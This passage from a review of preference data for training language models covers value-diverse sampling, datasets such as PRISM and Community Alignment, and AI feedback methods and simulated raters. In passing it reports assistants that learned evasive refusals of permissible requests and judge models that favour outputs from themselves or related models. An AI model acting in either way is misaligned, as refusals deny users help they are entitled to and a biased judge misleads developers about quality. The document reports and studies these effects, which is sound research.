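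Three of the four replies differed in the values they expressed. For 70% of the prompts, they varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance. Two replies took opposite ends of the dimension, and the third was balanced. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote all three, and the researchers picked and labelled them by hand. The fourth reply was Llama's default answer.

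The researchers gave each choice a score of 0 for a traditional or survival reply, 0.5 for a balanced one, and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one. People's average scores centred on the balanced replies but spread in every direction. They varied widely within each of the five countries, but the countries looked much alike.

Next, 21 leading models answered the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged where each answer stood relative to the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models were, on average, both secular-rational and self-expressive, but 59% of people scored below every model on at least one of these two dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some of them switched to traditional and survival-oriented answers.

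The 59% is probably too high, because the scores for people are much noisier than the scores for models. Each model's score averages all the relevant prompts, but each person saw only about seven prompts on each dimension. The main analysis also left out every choice of Llama's default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time, so an average American's score on each dimension rests on about three choices. Even if everyone had the same tastes and was equally likely to choose any of the three remaining replies, scores based on three choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1.

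People chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Many people evidently like what a model writes without special instructions, though perhaps for its style rather than its values. The default answers were mostly secular-rational or self-expressive. When the researchers included them, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed evenly balanced between traditional and secular values, so the demand for traditional replies doesn't depend on leaving the default out.

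### Why more randomness did not help

Developers usually generate candidate replies by running a model several times on the same prompt. When Zhang and colleagues did this, a set of four replies contained at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time, averaged across the models, and at least one survival-oriented reply 30% of the time.

If every reply had the same independent chance of being traditional, a rate of 15% per set would mean a chance of about 4% per reply. A rater would have to read 23 replies for a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. The real number of replies needed would be higher, because some prompts almost never produce a traditional one.

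Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, did not steadily increase the range of values in its responses. They tried settings from zero to one. Most of a model's alternative words are other ways of making the same point, such as "I'm so sorry" in place of "I'm sorry to hear that". Random changes of wording seldom produce a reply with different content, such as a religious one.

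Asking for variety worked much better. Zhang and colleagues told a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single output, so that it could take the earlier replies into account when writing the later ones. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value.

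GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. In the ordinary set, all four replies began "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. In the diverse set, one reply offered to talk through the task, another suggested working on it for just five minutes, and another defended slowing down for a conversation. The model could write all of these replies but seldom did without being prompted to.

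### Training on PRISM's candidates

Taking candidates from many models also widens the choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people from Prolific, who were born in 75 countries. The researchers asked for some conversations about participants' values and some about subjects that divide their communities. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-rated model then wrote both candidates in each later turn. These two candidates were more alike than the opening answers, and their ratings were closer together.

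The participants disagreed considerably about the models. In the American sample, even the most popular model would be the first choice of only 45% of people who saw it beside three others chosen at random. But models can differ in many ways besides values. For example, longer answers got higher ratings, and refusals got much lower ones.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether candidates like these could teach a model any of the four kinds of values. They prepared three sets of candidates for PRISM's opening prompts: the original answers from 21 models, ordinary answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and deliberately diverse answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o played a rater who always chose the answer that best fit one of the four kinds, such as the most traditional answer or the most secular one. The researchers trained Llama on those choices and had GPT-4o compare its new answers with its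 old ones. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after training with DPO.

| Values rewarded | One model, ordinary answers | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

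Asking one model for varied answers was therefore far more useful than having 21 models answer independently. With ordinary candidates, GPT-4o often had to choose between answers that expressed the same values. The researchers broke ties at random, so those labels gave the model no information about values.

A smaller Llama model trained on the original PRISM answers with a reinforcement learning method still reached a 65.0% win rate on survival values, so the paper's claim that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from PRISM is slightly too strong. Even diverse answers made little difference for three of the four values when the researchers showed Llama ten examples instead of retraining it.

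GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results. Using the same rater throughout makes the setup suitable for testing how much the candidate responses matter. It doesn't show that religious people would prefer the model trained on traditional answers, since that model was trained on answers that GPT-4o chose as traditional. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge scored 85.8% on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival dimension.

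The survey has other limits. The researchers supplied its 60 prompts, and people might judge answers to their own questions differently. The researchers also picked replies that were clearly distinct, which gave people more room to disagree than an ordinary set would. Two dimensions can't capture everything people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues note that this matters less for the negative result, because a method that misses such broad differences will probably miss finer ones too. The evidence for diverse sampling is weaker, since they tested its benefits only on the same two dimensions.

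### How alike different models write

Other researchers have measured how similar models' answers are in meaning, rather than in the values they express. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and score the similarity of each pair, up to a maximum of 1. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

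Jiang and colleagues also raised the temperature to 2, twice the highest setting Zhang and colleagues tried, and used a sampling method that excludes very unlikely words to keep the text coherent. Even then, 81% of the pairs scored above 0.7.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar sensible answers to the same question have to be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues compared their pairs only with pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which score about 0.1. Schaeffer's team measured the similarity of answers that address the same question but express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Those pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often,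 so the effect is real but smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had asked people the same questions. In their own test of 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river, but people have used that image since antiquity and might choose it just as often. They tried to collect human answers in a small online pilot but left out the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

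In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used volunteers' answers from the second release of OpenAssistant's data as a human comparison. Several volunteers had often answered the same prompt, and the researchers gave 390 of those prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 openly available models.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From different people | 0.657 |
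| From different models | 0.750 |
| From the same model | 0.857 |

Switching models therefore adds variety, but only about half as much as switching to people would. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages, with Basque the exception. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap in similarity between one model's answers and different people's. The researchers did not repeat this check for different models. Some OpenAssistant volunteers pasted in ChatGPT's answers, which would make the human answers look more alike, so the true gap may be larger. Wenger and Kenett (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *We're Different, We're the Same* using standard creativity tests, even after controlling for answer structure.

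Similarity in meaning is only indirect evidence about values. Two condolence messages can share most of their content but differ in one sentence about God, which may be the sentence a reader cares about most. The embedding studies make it more plausible that candidate responses from several models will omit the same values, but identifying a particular omission takes a test like Zhang and colleagues' survey.

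The similarity also seems to begin early in a model's development. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) measured it at successive stages of training. Answers were already very similar after the model had learned to follow instructions from examples, and later training on preferences made them only slightly more so. The researchers also added one example of an unusual metaphor, which compared time to a sandwich. The trained model never used it and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Models picked up an unusual metaphor only after the examples included five to seven copies of it. Developers therefore can't expect much more variety from a model that hasn't yet been trained on preferences, or from adding a few original examples.

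### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used diverse sampling to build a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can tell real disagreement among the public from one rater's carelessness. Raters chose among four answers in each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three were diverse and one was a default answer, and in later turns all four were diverse.

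The researchers instructed raters to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. They removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks, as well as people they suspected of using AI to write their explanations. The instructions and written explanations were in English, so the dataset leaves out people who speak no English.

Community Alignment's candidate answers are more varied than PRISM's, but its raters recorded only their favourite of the four. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that this leaves the order of the other three unknown, whereas PRISM has a score for every answer.

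The raters chose from a wider range of responses than usual, but Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of them. It also wrote the first drafts of the prompts that the researchers supplied.

### Other ways to widen the choice

When a model writes from an unfamiliar perspective, its response may not satisfy people who hold that perspective. Suppose 40% of mourners want a spiritual reply, and the diverse set includes one that mentions faith in general terms. If half of those mourners find it hollow and choose a secular reply instead, only 20% of mourners will have chosen the spiritual reply. The developer could easily underestimate how many mourners want a spiritual reply because the one offered was badly written.

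Responses written by models also tend to vary only in the ways someone asks for. For *FaST* (2025), GPT-4o wrote four answers to each question, varying their complexity, length and tone. Choices among those answers could show whether a user likes short explanations, but the answers weren't meant to reveal a preference for religious ones. GPT-4o also made the choices on behalf of invented users, so no person wrote the answers or chose among them.

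People could write the candidates instead. Some datasets already use answers from online forums, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes these as less useful for learning general preferences. Human-written answers also cost more, and they are less suitable for teaching the model in training because their style differs from its own. Developers would also have to check that people had written them, and Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot failed at this. Adding a human-written answer to only a small share of the sets would be cheaper. If raters chose that answer much more often than its length and polish would predict, the model's own candidates would probably be missing something.

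Raters could also edit the best candidate. If a rater adds a short prayer to reply A, the edited version becomes a new candidate, and the rater's preference for it over the original shows what was missing. But an edit usually keeps most of the draft, and a rater paid by the item has little reason to change more than a word. Editing also gives raters a new reason to consult a chatbot.

A "none of these" option takes almost no time. If 40% of people chose it for the grief prompt, the developer would know that those people found none of the candidates acceptable, though not why. To use these answers in training, the developer can treat "none of these" as another candidate with a fixed score of zero, so that replies people like less than that option get negative scores. PRISM's slider gives similar information, because a participant can rate all four answers poorly, but the developer loses that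 information by converting the ratings into pairs.

Written comments can show what was missing from the responses, but much depends on what raters are asked. In Community Alignment, raters explained why they had chosen an answer for 44% of the comparisons, which invites them to describe the answers they were shown. PRISM participants were asked after each conversation what an ideal one would have looked like and what, if anything, was missing, so a religious participant could answer that they had wanted a prayer.

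Specific requests also seem more reliable than general ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what PRISM participants said they wanted with what they rewarded. People who asked for longer or shorter answers tended to rate such answers higher. But how important participants said broad qualities were had almost no relationship, on average, with how much they rewarded the text features that the researchers had chosen to represent those qualities. Someone must also turn the comments into training data, and if a model does this, it may miss the same things it left out of the candidate responses.

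Zhang and colleagues tried a more open method before their main survey. They recruited about 200 people in each of the five countries on Remesh, a platform where people can write their own answers and vote on each other's. Participants could describe the reply they wanted if none of those offered suited them, and they also wrote their own ideal replies to four more prompts. A developer could use votes on such replies to learn which ones many people want, including kinds that the model hadn't produced and the researchers hadn't thought of. The researchers used the replies to decide which values to study, then used Llama to write the candidates for the main survey.

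## Training on simulated raters

When models write all the candidate responses, a person can still choose between them. With AI feedback, a model judge makes that choice instead. The model's share of the labels, *e* in the mixture formula, is then 1, so the labels follow the model's own rate, *m*. People influence the labels only through the instructions they write for the judge and what the judge learned about people in training.

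### From a principle to a label

Suppose a developer wants to compare two explanations of a tax rule, A and B. The developer gives a judge model the user's question, both explanations and a written principle, such as that the better explanation is the one a busy person would find clearer, then asks which explanation fits the principle better. The developer can record the answer as an ordinary win or use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two letters. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.24 and "B" 0.06, with the rest spread over other words, A has 80% of the total for the two letters, so the label is 0.8.

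The reward model then learns from the label, *q*, by lowering this quantity:

$$-q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

For a label *q*, the loss is smallest when the score gap equals the natural logarithm of *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 1.39 for a label of 0.8. If the label records only which response won, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap grows. The rest of the training is the same as with human labels.

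A label of 0.8 is the judge's probability that A is the better response, not the share of people who would choose A. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found their judge's probabilities reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 80% were correct about 80% of the time. But they tested this on comparisons they had written themselves, each with one accepted answer. A judge can pass such a test and still give 80% to a response that only half of people prefer.

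The order of two responses can also affect which one a judge model prefers, especially if the model is small. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) therefore had their judge read every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has since spread from pairwise labels to rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria against which a judge scores a response, and developers use rubrics to train models on tasks that have no checkable answer.

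### Where people still decide

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaced human labels of harm with an AI's judgments, based on principles that people wrote. The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The assistant criticised and revised its own answers according to the principles, and a new model learned to imitate the revisions. That model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the less harmful answer in each pair, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

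The reward model learned from 182,831 of these machine-labelled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. People supplied 43% of the labels, but none of those about harm.

When the researchers asked the judge to reason before answering, it gave probabilities near 0% or 100% for every pair, and the assistant trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. They fixed this by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target score gap at about 0.4. Training for too long also produced an assistant that told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve.

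This correction comes from people, but it depends on someone noticing the problem, because an AI judge with fixed principles would keep rewarding a reassuring tone after the public tired of it.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied AI feedback to a much wider range of requests. They collected 255,864 responses from 17 models to 63,967 prompts, and GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers wrote a guide to what each score meant and had GPT-4 score four responses together so that its standards would vary less. To train one reward model, they averaged the four scores, and so chose a single trade-off between the four qualities for the whole dataset. For example, a response with 5 for truthfulness and 3 for helpfulness ties with one that has those two scores reversed, if their other scores match.

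### How people rated the trained models

Lee and colleagues directly compared human and AI labels for the same task, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained one model on existing human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, and people ranked the two models' responses without ties. People preferred the AI-trained model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, and neither figure differed significantly from an even split. In a separate safety test, people rated 88% of the AI-trained model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained model and 64% for the model before either kind of training.

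The AI and human labels often differed. PaLM 2 matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, even though the researchers had kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident. Its best result for helpfulness was 69%. Many of the differences were probably noise or cancelled out in training. A much smaller judge matched only 62.7% of the human choices on summaries, but people still preferred the model trained on its labels over the starting model 68% of the time. The figure for the larger judge was 71%, which was not significantly different. But in another test, the more accurate of two sets of AI labels produced a significantly better model.

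An even split between two models is weak evidence of whose preferences they learned, because the readers could all be indifferent, or half could strongly prefer one model and half the other.

In Bai and colleagues' tests, crowdworkers found the AI-trained assistant less harmful than human-trained ones that were equally helpful. Part of its advantage came from a change in the instructions. The workers who had labelled the human training data often rewarded evasive refusals, and the human-trained assistants learned to give them. For the final comparison, the researchers told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections. The earlier workers had not received this instruction.

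*UltraFeedback* had three students judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. The paper also trained an assistant on the AI feedback and compared its answers with those of older OpenAI models. Averaged across three benchmarks, the assistant won 67.3% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged and 64.3% by the students' majority vote.

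Those averages look close because larger differences on the two benchmarks cancelled out. On UltraChat, GPT-4 gave the assistant 61.0% of the wins and the students gave it 46.3%. On Evol-Instruct, GPT-4 gave it 57.1% and the students 68.1%. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 41 and 91 pairs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, agreement on an overall win rate is weak evidence that a judge and people prefer the same answers.

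### Simulating a crowd with AlpacaFarm

A single simulated judge gives much more consistent labels than a group of people. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a simulated crowd as inconsistent as a real one, so that researchers could test training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. They created 13 judges by giving several OpenAI models different prompts and examples, and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. If the judges favour a response 90% of the time, the reversals lower the recorded rate to 70%. In the mixture formula, reversing a quarter of the labels has the same effect as replacing half of them with coin flips.

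The researchers checked the judges against 16 Mechanical Turk workers, chosen from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. Before the random reversals, the judges matched the majority of three workers on 65% of pairs. Another worker matched that majority on 66%, and one GPT-4 prompt matched it on 68%. The comparison therefore shows that the judges resembled a small group chosen for agreeing with the researchers. If any of the workers consulted a chatbot, as many on the same platform did for a summarising task that year, the agreement would also be inflated.

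The noise was useful for studying training. When the researchers trained assistants on human labels and pushed them too hard towards high reward scores, people eventually liked their answers less. The noisy simulated crowd reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 judge did not, so a researcher relying on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that more training was always better. The simulated and human rankings of the models they compared had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

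The noise was harmful for training an assistant that people would like. The table shows how often human workers preferred each assistant's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Source of the preference labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (trained only on example answers) | 44% |
| 13 judges with a quarter of labels reversed | 43% |
| One GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 55% |

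Human labels produced the best assistant here, unlike in Lee and colleagues' experiments. But the workers who judged the results came from the same small pool that had labelled the training data, so the winning assistant had learned those workers' tastes, including a preference for longer answers. Other people might have preferred it by a smaller margin.

Random reversals also reproduce only how often people disagree. Real disagreement has a pattern. For example, a religious rater and a secular one may reliably choose different condolence messages. Simulated raters with random noise don't form such groups, so a method that performs well on them could still fail to serve a minority.

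### A population of profiles

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate disagreement that follows a pattern. They built 1,586 profiles of imaginary Americans from individual records in a US Census Bureau survey, adding personality traits, values and habits. GPT-4 filled in details such as lifestyle and removed self-contradictory profiles. For questions, they used 3,868 opening messages from PRISM that GPT-4 had classed as controversial. They matched questions to profiles at random so that a model couldn't learn to associate a topic with a group instead of learning what the group's members wanted.

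Next, GPT-4 answered the question without seeing the profile, then rewrote its answer to suit the profile. The researchers assumed that the imaginary person would always prefer the rewritten answer and labelled it as the winner. When GPT-4 played the person and compared the two, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time. We can conclude from this that GPT-4 can recognise its own attempt to please a profile, but not that a real person with those traits would be pleased.

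Repeating this 200 times for each profile gave 317,200 pairs. In terms of the grief example, the pairs include both spiritual and secular replies, but GPT-4 decided which imaginary people wanted spiritual ones and what those replies should include.

To validate GPT-4's role-playing, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people on Prolific. Each person read one of 20 profiles and answered ten questions as the person described would. For each profile, the majority answer to each question served as the human standard. GPT-4's agreement with this standard was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two answers are equally common, a kappa in that range means matching on 80% to 90% of questions.

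The participants were also role-playing the profiles, and the researchers did not choose people who matched them. A young city-dweller asked to answer as a retired farmer may draw on the same stereotypes as GPT-4. The result is evidence that the model interprets a profile much as other readers do, but testing whether it represents farmers would require asking farmers. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback may not match real preferences and could perpetuate stereotypes, and that role-playing may work less well for marginalised groups.

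### Judges that favour related models

A judge model can also distort the labels by favouring text written by itself or by related models, a tendency called self-preference. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which judges could recognise their own answers and preferred them. It also compares two leaderboards: AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. GPT-4 ranked itself one place higher than people did, and ranked three Vicuna models, which had been trained on ChatGPT conversations, an average of 1.33 places higher. These differences are only suggestive because they come from four models and one judge.

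In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small "student" model learned to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. Li and colleagues call it preference leakage when a judge favours a student because the student learned from the judge or a related model.

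Each student's score is the win rate its own teacher gives it minus the average win rate it gets from the two teachers, all divided by that average. The final score is the average of the two students' scores. If each teacher gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, the score would be (0.62 − 0.50)/0.50, or 24%. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student.

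| How the student learned | The judge's relation to the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | Same model | 23.6% |
| Imitating answers | The teacher had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Imitating answers | Close version in the same family | 8.9% |
| Imitating answers | More distant version in the same family | 2.8% |
| DPO on the teacher's preference labels | Same model | 5.2% |
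| Reading four examples, with no training | Same model | −2.7% |

Copied text therefore passed on a teacher's tastes much more strongly than preference labels did. In the DPO test, the students first learned from human-written answers and then wrote the candidate answers themselves, so the teachers only chose between them. The 5.2% result is equivalent to each teacher giving its own student about 53% of the wins. A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer may pass on more of the chatbot's style than one who copies its verdict on two existing answers.

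The effect also varied between pairs of models. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with Mistral as the student and 1.7% with the larger Qwen 2.5 14B. But the score only compares the two judges with each other, so if both had the same bias, such as towards long bulleted answers, they would favour the same student and the score would be close to zero.

Human labels can show whether a judge's favouritism is a mistake. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a student model that had learned from GPT-4 or a related model. GPT-4's errors in favour of the student model exceeded its errors against it by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but rewording the answers slightly increased it. In another test, rewriting answers to remove their style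 roughly halved the leakage score, a measure of this favouritism, from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini.

Leakage was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on subjective tasks such as writing, where developers have no answer key to correct it. The judges could rarely identify their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text is a poor safeguard against leakage.

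A developer who uses one model both to label the training data and to test the result may mistake this favouritism for progress. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 for both. However, Claude 3 Sonnet, which had not labelled the data, gave their assistant a higher win rate than GPT-4 did (76.1% against 67.3%). This favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but both models rated the assistant more highly than people did.

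### Arguments for AI feedback

The simplest argument for AI feedback is that it costs less than human feedback. Dubois and colleagues paid $6 for 1,000 simulated labels and about $300 for 1,000 human ones, and Lee and colleagues estimated a saving of more than 90%. The lower cost also lets small research groups study methods that only large companies could otherwise afford.

Models are also more consistent than human raters. In *AlpacaFarm*, a single human judgment differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while a single GPT-4 judgment differed from the majority of three GPT-4 judgments 10% of the time. Consistent labels make a training signal easier to learn, but this helps only if the judge is usually right, because a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake across many labels.

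Bai and colleagues put more weight on being able to inspect the principles. They argue that people can read 16 principles and object to one, but cannot work out what tens of thousands of human labels collectively reward by reading them. A developer can also change a principle without paying for new human labels. Human raters usually follow written instructions too, so part of the gain in transparency comes from publishing the principles rather than from replacing the raters. How the judge model interprets a word like "polite" also remains hidden, though asking it to write out its reasoning may help. Bai and colleagues warn that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made, and say a broader group of people should develop the principles in future.

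AI labelling can also spare workers hours of comparing abusive or disturbing responses. Constitutional AI reduced this work but still relied on crowdworkers, who had written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and judged thousands of exchanges when the researchers tested the finished models.

These advantages do not apply equally to every task. Lee and colleagues warn that an AI judge can pass its biases on to models trained on its judgments, and that those models may amplify them. For medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard. They also tried combining human and AI labels, but this did no better than human labels alone.

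### What developers disclose

Recent disclosures name the sources of training data but not the proportion from each. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' training and testing, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. It also says that Anthropic hires crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Neither the section on training data nor the one on crowd workers states how many preference labels came from people or from models. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the two models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

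Other documents mention additional data sources but don't give their proportions. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *Anthropic Transparency Report* says that the company uses both human annotation and model-generated data. Anthropic's online summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 adds that the training mix may include data from user feedback. The exact counts for Constitutional AI come from a research paper on an experimental system and don't show how Anthropic trains its current products.

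*Skywork-Reward-V2* discloses much more, including how many training pairs came from the human-guided stage, but it counts labels as human even when the annotators had consulted chatbots.

A single percentage would also leave out which questions people answered. In Constitutional AI, people made all the helpfulness labels and a model made all the harmlessness labels, so the human share was 43% overall. A developer who had people label 43% of each set would report the same figure.

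## Simulated and real raters compared on the same tasks

Giving a model a person's profile can make its answers sound like that person's, even when the person would have answered differently. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give people and their simulated counterparts the same task. Kirk and colleagues did this for preference judgments in *PRISM-X*, and survey researchers have run many similar tests. Simulated people often come close to a population's averages, but they are much worse at predicting what a given person wants.

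### The paired experiment in PRISM-X

Each of the 530 participants who returned in 2025 took part in four rounds. In one they could talk about anything, and in the others they discussed their values, a controversial subject or their emotional wellbeing. They opened each round with a single message to four anonymous models, talked with all four side by side for at least two minutes, and then ranked them.

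GPT-4o then took each participant's place. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details and what they had written in 2023 about their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. In the easier version of the task, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked them. In the harder version, it received only the instruction for the round, held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those. Starting from the participant's real opening message made little difference here.

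After excluding rounds with technical errors, the researchers had 1,855 rounds from 497 people. They gave each model an overall score using the Plackett-Luce formula, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. The scores from GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores from people's rankings when GPT-4o read the real conversations, and 0.98 when it held its own conversations.

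These high correlations are limited evidence of agreement because they cover only four models. GPT-4o also reversed people's order of the top two models when it read the real conversations, although people rated those two almost equally. On average, they scored the model trained on each participant's own tastes only 1.46 points out of 100 above the one trained on everyone's.

### Agreement with individuals

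Kirk and colleagues measured agreement with each participant using Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. If two rankings put *C* of those pairs in the same order and *D* in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Suppose a participant ranks the models A, B, C, D and GPT-4o ranks them B, A, D, C. They agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so tau is 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

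| Ranking compared with the participant's | Average tau | Pairs in the same order (approx.) | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent people were with themselves. Participants both ranked the four conversations and rated each one out of 100, and the two often disagreed. No simulation could reasonably be expected to match a ranking that the participant's own ratings did not match. But people gave both answers in the same round and would probably have been less consistent a month later, so 0.57 is a demanding standard. The comparison is also unfair in the harder version of the task, because GPT-4o ranked different conversations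 from the ones the participant had ranked. The figure of 0.22 is the better measure of how well GPT-4o could predict a person's judgment.

A prediction that ignores the profile can still beat random guessing. The reported odds imply that people ranked the individually trained model first in about a third of rounds, so always naming that model would have matched the same share of first choices. GPT-4o did no better than this after holding its own conversations. It did somewhat better after reading the participants' real conversations, perhaps partly because their messages showed which replies they had liked.

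A simulation can match real raters' average preference without matching their individual choices. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer the plain explanation of a tax rule and 30 prefer the formatted one. A simulation that produces the same 70 and 30 choices but assigns them to people at random matches the average exactly. On average, it would match only 58 of the individual raters, 49 who prefer the plain explanation and 9 who prefer the formatted one. A simulation that always chose the plain explanation would match 70 raters, but its results would show no one preferring the formatted one.

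### Position and shared tastes

The order in which GPT-4o read the conversations was one source of individual error. When it had held the conversations itself, it ranked the model it read first as best 44.9% of the time and the model it read last as best 7.2% of the time. When it read the participants' conversations, it did so 33.8% and 15.0% of the time. People chose the model in each position between 23.2% and 28.6% of the time, which is much closer to an even split.

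Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order in every round, so each model benefited equally often. The bias largely cancelled out of the averages but still affected individual rankings. If a developer always placed its newest model first, the averages would be wrong too.

GPT-4o also shared some of people's general preferences. Longer, more specific and more sycophantic responses raised a model's chances of being ranked first about as much with GPT-4o as with people. Relationship-seeking responses raised those chances only with people. A judge with these preferences could rank four models much as a group of people would without using the individual profiles, which may explain why the averages matched so well.

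### What simulated people talked about

Simulated people who hold their own conversations also choose what to talk about. GPT-4o tended to raise familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income, remote work and work-life balance. Some topics came up only with real people, including abortion, immigration to the UK, the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and news events from after GPT-4o's training data ended. The researchers attribute the absence of sensitive political topics from the simulated conversations to safety training, which they say makes models avoid raising them.

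The simulated participants also resembled one another much more than real ones did. Kirk and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between any two users' messages, then compared the distances between real users with those between simulated ones. The statistic they used, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), was above 0.90 for every type of conversation. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where real people's messages varied most and GPT-4o's stayed tightly clustered.

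A language model graded the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits.

| Trait of the user's messages | Real people | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.54 | 3.93 |
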